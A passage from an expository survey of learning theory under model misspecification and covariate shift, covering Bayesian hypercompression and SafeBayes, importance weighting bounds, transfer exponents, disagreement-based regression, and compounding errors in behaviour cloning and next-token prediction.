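In the well-specified version, Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/40. In the misspecified version, each example had a 50% chance of having all its inputs and Y exactly zero, which put it exactly on the true line. Otherwise, it followed the same formula with noise variance 1/20, so the average noise variance stayed at 1/40. The model class was now wrong only in assuming constant noise variance. The four-input model still contained the true relation between the inputs and the average of Y, as well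 as the distribution closest to the true one and the predictor with the smallest squared error.

Bayesian averaging did very well in the well-specified version. In the misspecified one, the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs. Up to about 100 examples, the average squared error was about three times that of the best model, and the learner's estimate of its error was too low. Performance recovered with more data, but it took much more when the class had 100 inputs instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but did not prove, that with infinitely many inputs it would never recover. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that Bayesian averaging fails permanently in a more artificial classification problem.

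During the bad period, the log loss was excellent. The Bayesian prediction averages many Gaussian models and need not resemble any of them. Here its variance was very small at zero, where half of the data lay, and its mean was wrong almost everywhere else. The improvement in log loss at zero outweighed the worsening elsewhere, so the average had a lower log loss than the best single model. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter code for the data.

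For a single Gaussian model with variance σ², the expected log loss is the expected squared error divided by 2σ², plus a term that depends only on σ². A model with nearly optimal log loss therefore has nearly optimal squared error too. This relationship does not hold for averages of models, so the mixture bound does not limit the squared error or the error in the coefficient estimates. The models in the average can all have the wrong coefficients and still combine into a forecast with low log loss.

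A Bayesian who trusted the prior would consider hypercompression almost impossible. If the data came from a model drawn from the prior, the average would beat that model's total log loss by K or more with probability at most e^(−K). After about 90 examples, the average was ahead by more than 30, which would have probability below one in ten trillion under that assumption.

Hypercompression cannot occur in a convex class, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. But for this regression, convexity would mean allowing the noise to be any mixture of Gaussians, which is impractical. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they deliberately chose an example that would cause trouble, and that how often real data behave this way needs further study. Cross-validation, which is not a Bayesian method, also had severe problems when they used it to choose the number of inputs.

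### Learning more slowly

Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. The result is a generalised posterior, which equals the ordinary Bayesian posterior when η = 1 and the prior when η = 0.

The coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads shows why a smaller η can help. A head multiplies the odds of the worse model (0.2) over the better one (0.8) by 1/4, and a tail multiplies them by 4. The average factor is 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.75, so the average odds for the worse model grow with every toss because of rare but extreme runs. With a learning rate of η, the average factor is 0.6 × 4^(−η) + 0.4 × 4^η, which is at most 1 when η is positive and no more than about 0.29. The average odds then never exceed their starting value of 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the worse model has odds of at least K to 1 after any given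 number of tosses is at most 1/K. If the 0.8 model were correct, the average factor would be at most 1 even with η = 1. For a fair coin, neither model is better, and no positive η keeps the average factor at or below 1.

The right η depends on the unknown P, so the learner has to estimate it. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm tries a grid of values. For each η it goes through the data in order and, before each update, computes the log loss that a single model drawn at random from the current generalised posterior would have, in expectation, on the next example. It then chooses the η with the smallest total. Because the loss is computed for single models and not for their averaged prediction, hypercompression does not distort the score. An ordinary Bayesian would choose η by the log loss of the averaged prediction, which tends to give a value near 1 and does not help.

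In the misspecified regression, SafeBayes chose learning rates below 1 and needed about twice as many examples as in the well-specified one, which is reasonable when half the examples carry almost no information. In the well-specified regression, it did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. The supporting theorem is narrower than these results. It requires a limit on how much the models' probabilities can differ, which Gaussian regression violates, and it covers the average of all the posteriors so far instead of the latest one.

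A learning rate can also correct the width of intervals. In the bell-curve example, η = 1/4 doubles the posterior's standard deviation, exactly as required. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that with several parameters, one number cannot in general correct all the widths. Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing η and found that the method that tunes η directly for coverage, using resampled data, tended to come closest to the stated level. Martin co-invented that method, but the result is unsurprising because the other three have different aims. In some of Wu and Martin's examples, the misspecification was too severe for any of the four methods.

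### Scoring the average instead of the models

If averages can predict better than any single model, a learner who cares only about prediction might seek the best average. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes a posterior for this purpose. The ordinary posterior is the distribution over models that minimises the expected log loss of a single model drawn from it, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The predictively oriented (PrO) posterior instead minimises the log loss of the models' averaged prediction, plus the same kind of penalty. Other scoring rules can replace log loss if they are proper, meaning that the true distribution gets the best expected score.

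For the coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads, the ordinary posterior ends up with all its weight on 0.8 as data accumulate. The PrO posterior approaches weights of 2/3 on 0.8 and 1/3 on 0.2, a mixture that predicts heads with probability exactly 0.6. SafeBayes discourages mixing, so it suits someone who wants a single good model or an estimate of its parameters.

McLatchie and colleagues prove three results for large samples of independent data from one distribution, under regularity conditions:

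- If the class contains the truth, the PrO posterior's predictions are worse than those of the generalised posterior by at most the order of log n/√n.
- If some average beats every single model, PrO predictions are strictly better in expectation, and their score approaches that of the best average at a similar rate.
- If some average equals the truth, PrO predictions approach the truth, and their prediction intervals reach the stated coverage in the limit.

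When no average of the models equals the truth, correct coverage is not guaranteed, but coverage may still improve. In a test on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, the ordinary posterior's prediction intervals for redshift were overconfident at stated levels above 90 per cent, and the PrO posterior's coverage was far better.

The learner cannot simply update the old PrO posterior with a new observation and has to solve the optimisation again. The solution has no explicit formula, and the original algorithm, which moves a cloud of interacting parameter values, needs careful tuning and is impractical in high dimensions if applied naively. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative, an approximation that standard sampling software can handle. It uses m copies of the parameters at once, which adds an error of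 order 1/m to the predictive bound. Increasing m improves the approximation but makes the sampling problem larger.

The weights are also easy to misread. On 5,988 golf putts, the PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which McLatchie and colleagues suggest could reflect two groups of golfers. But the coin's weights of 2/3 and 1/3 are just the weights that make two false models predict correctly, not evidence of two kinds of coin. It is safer to use the PrO posterior as a warning. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) treats a clear difference between the PrO and ordinary posteriors as evidence that the model is wrong.

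### What the prior weights mean

If a prior weight is the probability that a model is true, someone who knows that every model is false should give them all zero weight, and Bayes' rule is then undefined. We could instead read the weight as the probability that the model is the closest to the truth in its class, since a false model can still be the closest. But the likelihood is the probability of the data if the model is true, not if it is the closest, so combining it with these weights is no longer a valid use of Bayes' rule. In the fair coin example, doing so gives odds of a million to one between two models that are equally close to the truth.

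Jewson reviews a second reading, in which the ordinary posterior is the solution to an optimisation problem that trades fit to the data against a penalty for moving away from the prior. The problem does not refer to a true model. The prior is a default, and the learner moves away from it when the better fit outweighs the penalty. One argument for measuring the penalty by KL divergence is that updating on the data in two batches then gives the same result as updating on all of it at once. This reading justifies the posterior only for someone who accepts the objective. It also leaves open the choice of learning rate, which sets how heavily fit counts against the penalty and therefore how wide every interval is.

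The mixture bound gives a more concrete reading of the weights, since the learner's total log loss can exceed model k's by at most ln(1/w_k). A weight of one half limits the excess to 0.7, and a weight of one in a million limits it to 13.8. Because the weights sum to 1, a tighter limit for some models means a looser one for others. Choosing the weights requires judging which models are likely to predict well, and that judgement makes sense even if the models are false. But this reading supports only forecasts scored by log loss. It gives no meaning to a statement such as "the coefficient lies between 0.1 and 0.2 with probability 95 per cent". Infra-Bayesianism departs further from the standard picture by replacing single distributions with sets of them.

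## How much is lost when only the inputs change?

Covariate shift changes only the distribution of the inputs. If H contains the right rule f, the PAC guarantee still holds in a weaker form. The guarantee gets weaker as the training data cover the inputs that matter in the test less well.

### The density-ratio bound

Suppose the density ratio is at most C, so that no input is more than C times likelier under Q than under P.

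1. A rule h errs on exactly those inputs where it disagrees with f. Its test error err_Q(h) is the sum of Q(x) over these inputs, or an integral if the inputs are continuous.
2. For each of them, Q(x) ≤ C·P(x).
3. Adding up, err_Q(h) ≤ C·err_P(h).

A learner that wants a test error of at most ε therefore needs err_P(h) ≤ ε/C. The PAC sample size grows as 1/ε, so C times as many examples suffice. For the class of 2^20 rules, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and C = 20, that means about 33,700 examples instead of 1,686. The paper *Domain adaptation* examines whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace a sample from the right one. Here it can, with at most C times as many examples.

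In the threshold example, let P be uniform on [0,1] and Q uniform on [0.475, 0.525], an interval of width 0.05 around the true threshold of 0.5. Inside the interval, Q has 20 times the density of P, so C = 20. A learned threshold of 0.501 misclassifies 0.1 per cent of training inputs and 2 per cent of test inputs. The error grows by a factor of 20, the most the bound allows. By the direct argument with two bands, guaranteeing a test error of 0.01 takes about 7,400 examples, compared with 369 without the shift.

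With many features, C is often too large to be useful. If the inputs have 50 independent features and the density ratio of each reaches 1.5, the ratio for the whole input reaches 1.5^50, or about 640 million.

The bound also requires f to be correct on the training inputs. Suppose H contains only the rules "always 0" and "always 1". Half of N possible inputs are labelled 1 and the rest 0. P is uniform on all N inputs, and Q is uniform on either those labelled 1 or those labelled 0. The density ratio is only 2 and one of the rules is perfect under Q, but labelled examples from P don't show which one. Unlabelled test inputs help only if some of them also appear in the labelled sample, which takes on the order of √N examples when nothing else connects inputs to labels. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the required sample size can grow without limit as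 the number of possible inputs grows, even for a small class that contains a perfect rule for the test distribution.

### The ε-weight ratio

The density-ratio bound allows for errors on any set of inputs, however rare. A weaker condition covers only sets on which rules in H can err and whose probability under Q is at least ε. The ε-weight ratio, r, is the smallest value of P(b)/Q(b) over all such sets b. If a rule has a test error of ε or more, the set on which it errs is one of these, so its error under P is at least rε. Any rule with err_P(h) < rε therefore has err_Q(h) < ε, and 1/r replaces C in the sample size.

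Suppose 0.5 per cent of test inputs are of a kind that never occurs in training, and the rest follow P. The density ratio is infinite. But any set with probability at least 0.01 under Q gets at least half of that probability from ordinary inputs, so r is at least 1/2 for ε = 0.01. Doubling the sample is therefore enough for a test error of 1 per cent. For a target of 0.5 per cent or less, the condition may give no guarantee, because a rule could be wrong on every input of the new kind.

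Where the errors fall matters too. If Q's narrow interval moves from around 0.5 to [0.1, 0.15], the density ratio is still 20, but a threshold makes test mistakes only if it is off by more than 0.35, and 1/r is only 2.5. This calculation relies on the true threshold being 0.5. A learner that must allow for a true threshold anywhere, including inside Q's interval, still faces a factor of 20.

### Importance weighting

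A learner that knows the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) can multiply the loss on each training example by it. This is importance weighting. It makes the average training loss an unbiased estimate of the test loss, because the P(x) in the denominator cancels:

Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · loss(x) = Σ Q(x) · loss(x).

The cancellation requires every test input to have a positive probability under P.

With clean labels and the right rule in H, positive weights don't change which rules ERM can choose, because a rule that fits every example has zero loss whatever the weights. Weights matter when the labels are noisy or when no rule in H is right. In the misspecified case, they can also hurt learning. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues) describes two tasks that look identical in the training data, but reweighting greatly improves learning in one and ruins it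 in the other.

Unbiasedness says nothing about how far the estimate strays in a single sample. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that the second moment of the weights, the average of w(x)² under P, largely determines this. The weights have mean 1, so their variance is the second moment minus 1. Write s for the second moment, M for the largest weight and L for ln|H| + ln(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in a finite class satisfies

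err_Q(h) ≤ weighted training error + 2ML/(3n) + √(2sL/n).

The largest weight appears only in the term that shrinks as 1/n. If one training input in 10,000 has a weight of 100 and the others have 0.99, s is about 2, and the square-root term is only 1.4 times as large as without shift. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on s is unavoidable. If H contains a rule that is always wrong, and the variance is not too small, then with at least a fixed positive probability, some rule's weighted error differs from its test error by at least √((s − 1)/(4n)).

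This gives weighting a clear advantage when labels are noisy. If f gives each input its likelier label, the density-ratio bound holds for excess risk, so keeping the excess below ε after the shift requires an excess of at most ε/C under P. The agnostic sample size grows as 1/ε², so this multiplies the sample by C², or 400 for C = 20. Since s is never larger than C, the weighted bound requires at most about 20 times as many examples.

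A few huge weights can undo all this. Cortes and colleagues consider training inputs from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and test inputs from one with the same centre and standard deviation 10. The training data fall where test inputs are densest, but in a sample of 10,000, the most extreme training input lies about 4 from the centre and has a weight of roughly 275, compared with 0.1 for an example at the centre. A handful of such points outweighs thousands of others, and a wrong label on one of them can decide which rule the learner picks.

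For bell curves, the weights' second moment is finite only if the training standard deviation exceeds about 0.71 of the test one. In an experiment with two-dimensional mixtures of bell curves, weighted ERM converged fairly quickly when this ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50 per cent after 5,000 examples. Cortes and colleagues prove convergence even when the weights are unbounded, provided s is finite, though their simplest bound then shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2).

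Practitioners often cap the largest weights, which lowers the variance but brings back some bias. In the experiment at 0.75, capping the top 1 per cent of weights made the results worse, while grouping examples by weight and giving each example its group's average weight sped up convergence. All of these results assume that the weights are known, but in practice they usually have to be estimated, which adds further error.

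### Regression without weights

For regression, a learner can sometimes do as well as possible without weights. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) studies kernel ridge regression, which picks the function that minimises the average squared error plus λ times the function's squared norm, a measure of its roughness. It assumes that the true function belongs to the function space and that the density ratio is at most C.

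With a suitable λ, the unweighted method's test error is within a logarithmic factor of the best any method can guarantee. For a space with D free parameters and noise variance σ², this error is of order σ²CD/n, so C times as many examples are again enough to offset the shift. The learner needs at most an upper bound on the density ratio to choose λ. In richer spaces the best λ falls as C grows, because test inputs may be concentrated where the training data are sparse, and a heavy penalty would flatten the fitted function there.

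ERM does worse, even over a class that contains the true function. Ma and colleagues take the class of functions with norm at most 1 and construct cases in which C grows as n^(2/3). The worst-case test error of least squares over this class never falls below a fixed constant, while that of ridge regression shrinks roughly as n^(−2/9). Least squares picks the function in the class that best fits the data under P, which can be far from the best fit under Q. Ridge regression avoids this problem by using functions with a norm well above 1. Without a shift, restricting the search to a convex class that contains the true function does not slow the rate, so the shift removes a guarantee that well-specification otherwise provides.

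If the density ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, the paper's method uses the weights again, capped at √(ns). The cap rises with the sample size, so the bias it causes fades, and the method is again optimal up to logarithmic factors. This is consistent with the earlier experiment in which capping failed, because the cap there removed a fixed share of the weights.

### Transfer exponents

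A bounded density ratio is sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5, the training density is 4|x − 0.5| on [0,1], and the test distribution Q is uniform. The density ratio is infinite at 0.5 because the training density is zero there. A threshold that is off by t has a test error of t and a training error of 2t², so err_Q(h) = √(err_P(h)/2). Learning still succeeds, but the extra data needed grows as the target error shrinks. A test error of 0.01 takes about 18,400 examples instead of 369, and a test error of 0.001 takes about 1.8 million instead of 3,700.

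Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure this price with a transfer exponent. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from P to Q if, for some constant K, every rule h in H satisfies

(excess error of h under Q)^ρ ≤ K · (excess error of h under P).

A bounded density ratio gives ρ = 1 when f is in H. The thinning example has ρ = 2, but ρ = 1 suffices in the opposite direction, from the uniform distribution to the thinning one. Transfer can therefore be harder in one direction than the other, which no symmetric measure of distance between P and Q can capture. The exponent can also be below 1 when P concentrates its inputs near the boundary. The learner then learns faster from the training data than it would from data drawn from the test distribution.

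The exponent also determines what labelled test data are worth. Suppose the learner has n_P labelled examples from P and n_Q from Q, H has VC dimension d, and the best rule is the same under both distributions. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the best guaranteed excess error under Q is, up to constants and logarithms,

min{ (d/n_P)^(1/((2 − β_P)ρ)), (d/n_Q)^(1/(2 − β_Q)) }.

The exponents β_P and β_Q describe the noise in each distribution and range from 0, which gives the slow agnostic rate, to 1, which gives the fast rate of clean labels. The lower bound holds for ρ ≥ 1 and noise exponents below 1.

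Because the rate is a minimum, a learner with both samples can guarantee no better order of error than one that uses only the more useful sample. If the training and test labels are equally noisy and ρ = 2, a million training examples are only about as useful as a thousand labelled examples from the test distribution, ignoring constants and d. If ρ = 1, they are as useful as a fixed fraction of a million such examples. Training examples are more useful when their labels are cleaner. If ρ = 2 but the training labels are clean and the test labels are as noisy as the theory allows, a training example is about as useful as a test example.

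In the thinning example with clean labels, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² training examples or 1/ε test labels. Based on the sample sizes worked out above, test labels are worth buying at ε = 0.01 if they cost less than about 50 times as much as training labels, and at ε = 0.001 if they cost less than about 500 times as much. The learner rarely knows ρ, but Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that buys both kinds of label in growing batches, uses unlabelled test inputs to check whether the training sample is already sufficient, and spends close to the minimum. They describe their procedures as theoretical.

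The minimum in the formula is a worst case over all problems with the same exponents, and some of these problems allow a lower error. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2026) shows that the training and test samples can complement each other when several rules do well in training but only some of them do well in the test. Suppose objects and backgrounds always match in the training photographs, so that a rule based on either is perfect there, but the background rule errs on half of the test photographs. Ten labelled test photographs will reveal at least one of its errors with probability above 99.9 per cent, and the large training sample can then refine the object rule. With a convex loss and a convex class, as in linear regression, the samples never complement each other in this way, and the better of the two sets the rate.

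### Test inputs that never occur in training

If P and Q have no inputs in common, the density ratio is infinite and importance weights are useless. Only the structure of H can then connect training error to test error. The simplest case is halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. They give x and 2x the same label, so a rule learned on a sphere of radius 1 has the same error on a sphere of radius 2, provided the true rule is also such a halfspace.

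Low-degree polynomials have a similar rigidity. For straight lines, a direct calculation shows that if P is uniform on [0,1] and Q on [2,3], the mean squared error under Q is at most about 50 times that under P. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, prove a general version. Let g be the difference between the learned and the true polynomial, both of degree at most k, and let Q be log-concave, as bell curves and uniform distributions on convex sets are. If P(x)/Q(x) is at most R, then for some constant K

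average of |g| under Q ≤ (2KkR)^k · average of |g| under P.

R is the inverse of the usual density ratio, and it can be finite even if most of Q's inputs never occur under P. Bounding R only prevents P from being concentrated in a tiny part of Q. The proof relies on the Carbery–Wright inequality, which implies that if a low-degree polynomial is close to zero on a sizeable part of a log-concave distribution, it must be small on average. When P and Q don't overlap, Kalavasis and colleagues link them through a third distribution that covers both, such as the uniform distribution on [0,3] in the example of the lines.

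The factor by which test error can exceed training error rises steeply with the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree 10 that stays between −1 and 1 on [0,1] can reach about 4.5 billion at x = 3, so a tiny training error may allow an enormous test error. But when the training and test inputs follow bell curves with different centres, the factor grows only as a power of the distance between them, while the density-ratio argument gives exponential growth.

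Smoothness can take the place of low degree. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, consider holomorphic functions (roughly, those described by power series) of infinitely many variables. They train on inputs spread uniformly over a box and prove that the error under any test distribution on a larger box falls as a power of n. The larger box can extend further only if the function is smoother or depends less on each variable. Apart from what noise contributes, the test error goes to zero even though the distance between P and Q stays the same.

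None of this carries over automatically to yes-or-no features. Suppose a feature x₁ is always −1 in training but is −1 and +1 equally often in the test. The functions 0 and x₁ + 1 both have degree at most 1 and agree on every training input, yet they differ by 2 on half of the test inputs. The cat and dog photographs whose corner pixel is always red present the same difficulty. Kalavasis and colleagues recover a transfer inequality for yes-or-no features, but only if no single feature has much influence on the difference between the learned function and the true one. If a feature never varies in the training data, we cannot use those data to confirm that it meets this condition.

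## What happens when the model is wrong and the inputs change as well?

Under misspecification alone, ERM still finds a rule close to the best in its class, and covariate shift alone often just increases the amount of data needed. When the two occur together, the shift can multiply the error from the wrong model, and no amount of training data reduces this larger error.

### Maximum likelihood with a correct model

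Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the training labels most probable, needs no correction for covariate shift if the model is well-specified and has a fixed number of parameters, d. Under smoothness conditions and with a large enough sample, its excess log loss on the test distribution is, up to a logarithmic factor, of order

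Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/n,

and no other method can guarantee a better order. I_P is the Fisher information under P, the average curvature of the log loss at the true parameter values, and I_Q is the same quantity under Q. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula comes from a short calculation.

1. After n examples, the errors in the estimated parameters have a covariance of about I_P⁻¹/n. Directions in which the training loss curves sharply are the ones that the data pin down well.
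2. A small parameter error v raises the test log loss by about ½vᵀI_Q v.
3. Averaging this cost over the errors gives Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/(2n).

If P and Q are the same, the trace is d.

Suppose y = βx plus noise of variance 1, and the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1 in training (P) and 4 in the test (Q). The estimated slope is typically off by about 1/√n, which gives a squared error of about x²/n at input x. This averages about 1/n under P and 4/n under Q, so four times as many training examples make up for the shift. The density-ratio bound guarantees nothing here, however, because the ratio has no upper limit. An input of 5, for example, is already about 5,900 times more likely under Q than under P.

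Importance weights would do harm here, because the training standard deviation is only half the test standard deviation and the weights have an infinite second moment. Ge and colleagues show more generally that, when the model is correct, their bound for weighted maximum likelihood is never lower than their bound for unweighted maximum likelihood. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that least squares can fail over a class containing the true function, because their class was infinite-dimensional and their density ratio grew with n.

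### When the best fit depends on the inputs

A wrong model has no true parameter value to estimate, and its best fit can change with the input distribution. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the model class contains only straight lines. Training inputs follow P, uniform on [0,2], and test inputs follow Q, uniform on [1,2], so the density ratio of Q to P never exceeds 2. Maximum likelihood with Gaussian noise converges to the best line under P, 2x − 2/3, as n grows. This line has a mean squared error of 0.089 under Q. The best line under Q is 3x − 13/6, with an error of 0.0056, about a sixteenth as large.

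Under P, the part of x² that the training line misses is uncorrelated with x, since otherwise changing the line's slope would improve the fit. Under Q, the missed part rises with x, so a larger slope would fit better. *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) describes the same effect for Gaussian inputs whose covariance changes, and notes that in special cases the residuals stay uncorrelated with the inputs after the shift.

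In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed maximum likelihood with importance weights for such cases. In the example of the lines, the weight is 2 on [1,2] and 0 elsewhere, so weighted maximum likelihood drops every input below 1 and approaches the best line under Q. If the true relation had been a line, the weighting would have discarded half of the data needlessly and doubled the expected excess error. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) treats covariate shift as serious when the regression model is misspecified, because unweighted training already approaches the right answer when the model is correctly specified.

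Ge and colleagues prove that if the density ratio is bounded, the excess loss of weighted maximum likelihood, measured from the best fit under Q, shrinks as 1/n. Their evidence that weighting is optimal is weaker than their result for plain maximum likelihood, because it covers only specially constructed distributions and model classes rather than all those that meet the conditions.

### Misspecification amplification

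Weighting requires knowledge of Q. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies algorithms that use no information about Q except an upper bound C on the density ratio. It assumes that H is finite and that one of its rules is within κ of the true regression function at every input. That rule therefore has a mean squared error of at most κ² under any Q.

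ERM may not find it. ERM's test error is at most C times its training error, which gives a bound of order

Cκ² + C ln(|H|/δ)/n.

The second term is the error that covariate shift usually adds, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The first term, which Amortila and colleagues call misspecification amplification, does not shrink with more data.

When the model is wrong and the inputs change, ERM can pick the rule that does worse on the new inputs, even from a class of only two rules. Suppose the true value is 0 for every input. The flat rule predicts 0.1 everywhere. The spiky rule predicts 0.49 on 4 per cent of training inputs and 0 on the rest. Under the training distribution P, the flat rule has a mean squared error of 0.01 and the spiky rule has 0.04 × 0.49² = 0.0096, so ERM with enough data picks the spiky rule. If the test distribution Q falls entirely on that 4 per cent, the density ratio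 there is 25 and the spiky rule's error is 0.24, compared with 0.01 for the flat rule.

Either failure alone would have been harmless. Without the shift, the spiky rule would be the slightly better choice. If the model were correctly specified, H would also contain the constant 0, and ERM would have no error under Q once the sample was large enough to identify that rule. When both failures occur, more data make things worse because ERM picks the spiky rule more often. If the labels are exactly 0, it does so in about 60 per cent of samples of 1,000 and in more than 99 per cent of samples of 100,000.

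Amortila and colleagues prove that whenever κ√C is at most 1/2, there is a class of two rules for which ERM's test error is arbitrarily close to Cκ². ERM compares rules only by their average error, so it can select a rule with large errors in a small region and smaller errors elsewhere over one that is close to the truth at every input. Averaging several rules, or minimising the largest error instead of the mean, also amplifies the error or fails in some other way.

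The problem arises when the gap κ stays the same as data accumulate. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) explains that misspecification in kernel regression typically means the true function is less regular than the functions in the class. Functions in the class can often still approximate it more and more closely, so the misspecification error can go to zero.

### Disagreement-based regression

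The spiky rule wins only because it is more accurate than the flat rule on the other 96 per cent of inputs, where both are nearly right. Amortila and colleagues remove this advantage with disagreement-based regression (DBR), which compares two rules only where their predictions differ substantially.

1. Choose a threshold τ, ideally 3κ.
2. For each pair of rules f and g, keep the training examples on which their predictions differ by at least τ.
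3. Add up f's squared loss minus g's on those examples, and divide by n.
4. Take the largest of these values over all g in H as the score of f.
5. Output the rule with the lowest score.

In the example, τ is 0.3. The two rules differ by 0.39 on the special 4 per cent of inputs and by 0.1 elsewhere, so only those 4 per cent count towards the scores. The spiky rule's loss there is 0.24 and the flat rule's is 0.01, so the spiky rule scores 0.04 × (0.24 − 0.01), or about 0.009. DBR outputs the flat rule because its score is lower, at 0, which comes from comparing it with itself.

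The proof for a general class follows the same idea. Let f̄ be a rule that is within κ of the truth everywhere.

1. Where a rule f differs from f̄ by at least 2κ, it is at least κ away from the truth, and f̄ is at most κ away. So f̄ loses no comparison except through sampling noise, and its score is close to zero.
2. DBR's output has the lowest score, so its score must be close to zero too. It therefore cannot do much worse than f̄ on the inputs where the two differ by τ or more. With τ at 3κ, it is clearly worse than f̄ on every such input, so these inputs must be rare under P.
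3. On all other inputs, DBR's output is within τ of f̄ and hence within τ + κ, or 4κ, of the truth.

The learner doesn't need to identify f̄, because each score already includes the comparison with it. When τ is at least 3κ, the variance of a comparison with f̄ is at most proportional to its mean, so the sampling noise shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, DBR's mean squared error under Q is at most

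17κ² + a term of order C ln(|H|/δ)/n.

Inputs with an error below 4κ contribute at most 16κ² to the bound, and the proof adds another κ² for the remaining inputs. The density ratio now multiplies only the term that shrinks to zero as the data grows.

The factor of 17 limits the practical value of the theorem. In the example, it allows an error of 0.17, not far below ERM's error of 0.24, although DBR's actual error is 0.01. The guarantee is a clear improvement only when C is much larger than 17. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the factor to 10 with slower convergence, and they leave the best possible factor open. They also show how to choose τ from the data when κ is unknown.

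Computation is a bigger obstacle. The filter makes the objective non-smooth and non-convex, and a direct search over 2^20 rules would have to compare about a trillion pairs. Amortila and colleagues have no efficient version, and they leave open how often amplification causes trouble in practice.

DBR's guarantee needs a rule that is close to the truth at every input, not just on average. Suppose H contains only the spiky rule. Its mean squared error under P is 0.0096, so the class is nearly right by that measure. But a learner restricted to H must output the spiky rule, whose error under Q is 0.24. A small average error under P does not rule out a small region where every rule in the class is badly wrong, and Q may concentrate there.

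### Errors that grow with the length of a sequence

Some learners produce their own covariate shift. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, but when it generates text, it continues from tokens it produced itself. A driving system that copies a human driver trains on the situations the human got into, then has to handle the ones its own steering leads to. A small mistake can take it into a situation rare in its training data, where it is likely to make larger mistakes.

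Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The learner treats an expert's recorded actions as labels and fits a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Suppose the policy errs in a fraction e of the situations the expert encounters, and each of T steps is worth up to one point. The policy makes roughly eT mistakes, each of which may spoil all the remaining steps, so the loss can reach the order of eT². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 points out of 100. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that this quadratic growth can occur. The later DAgger algorithm lets the learner act and asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reaches. Its loss grows only linearly in T if the learner can recover from a single mistake while losing few points.

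*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that log loss can avoid the growth without any help from the expert, provided the class contains the expert's policy. The log losses of the actions add up to the log loss of the whole sequence, apart from terms that do not depend on the policy, so behaviour cloning with log loss is maximum likelihood with each sequence as a single example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences is at most 2 ln(|H|/δ)/n, where n is the number of recorded sequences.

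The Hellinger distance between two distributions is zero if they are equal, and its square is at most 2. If every sequence gets a quality score between 0 and 1, the learner's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most this distance. For 2^20 policies, 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.058 for any sequence length T. The size of the policy class must not grow with T, which usually means using the same parameters at every step. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the normalised loss did not grow as T increased.

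### Next-token prediction with a wrong model

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what remains when the class does not contain the true distribution. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(learner, truth) ≤ A × (smallest D² of any model in H) + a term that vanishes as n grows,

where D is the Hellinger distance over whole sequences. If the approximation factor A grows with T, longer sequences amplify the misspecification. They prove that next-token prediction with log loss has this problem, even when the models' probabilities are well behaved.

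A simple case shows how this happens. Sequences consist of zeros and ones. After 99 per cent of prompts (the common ones), each token is 1 with probability 0.5. After the other 1 per cent (the rare ones), each token is 1 with probability 0.9. The class contains two models:

- The rarely wrong model is exactly right after common prompts but gives 1 a probability of 0.1 after rare ones.
- The slightly wrong model is exactly right after rare prompts but gives 1 a probability of 0.59 after common ones.

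For a single token, both models have a squared distance from the truth of about 0.008. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, the squared distance is 0.02 for the rarely wrong model, which is wrong after only 1 per cent of prompts, and 1.95, almost the maximum, for the slightly wrong model. The slightly wrong model typically produces about 590 ones where there should be about 500, so nearly all its sequences after common prompts are recognisably wrong. Yet training on next-token prediction with enough data favours the slightly wrong model, because its average excess log loss per token is 0.0163, compared with 0.0176 for the rarely wrong model.

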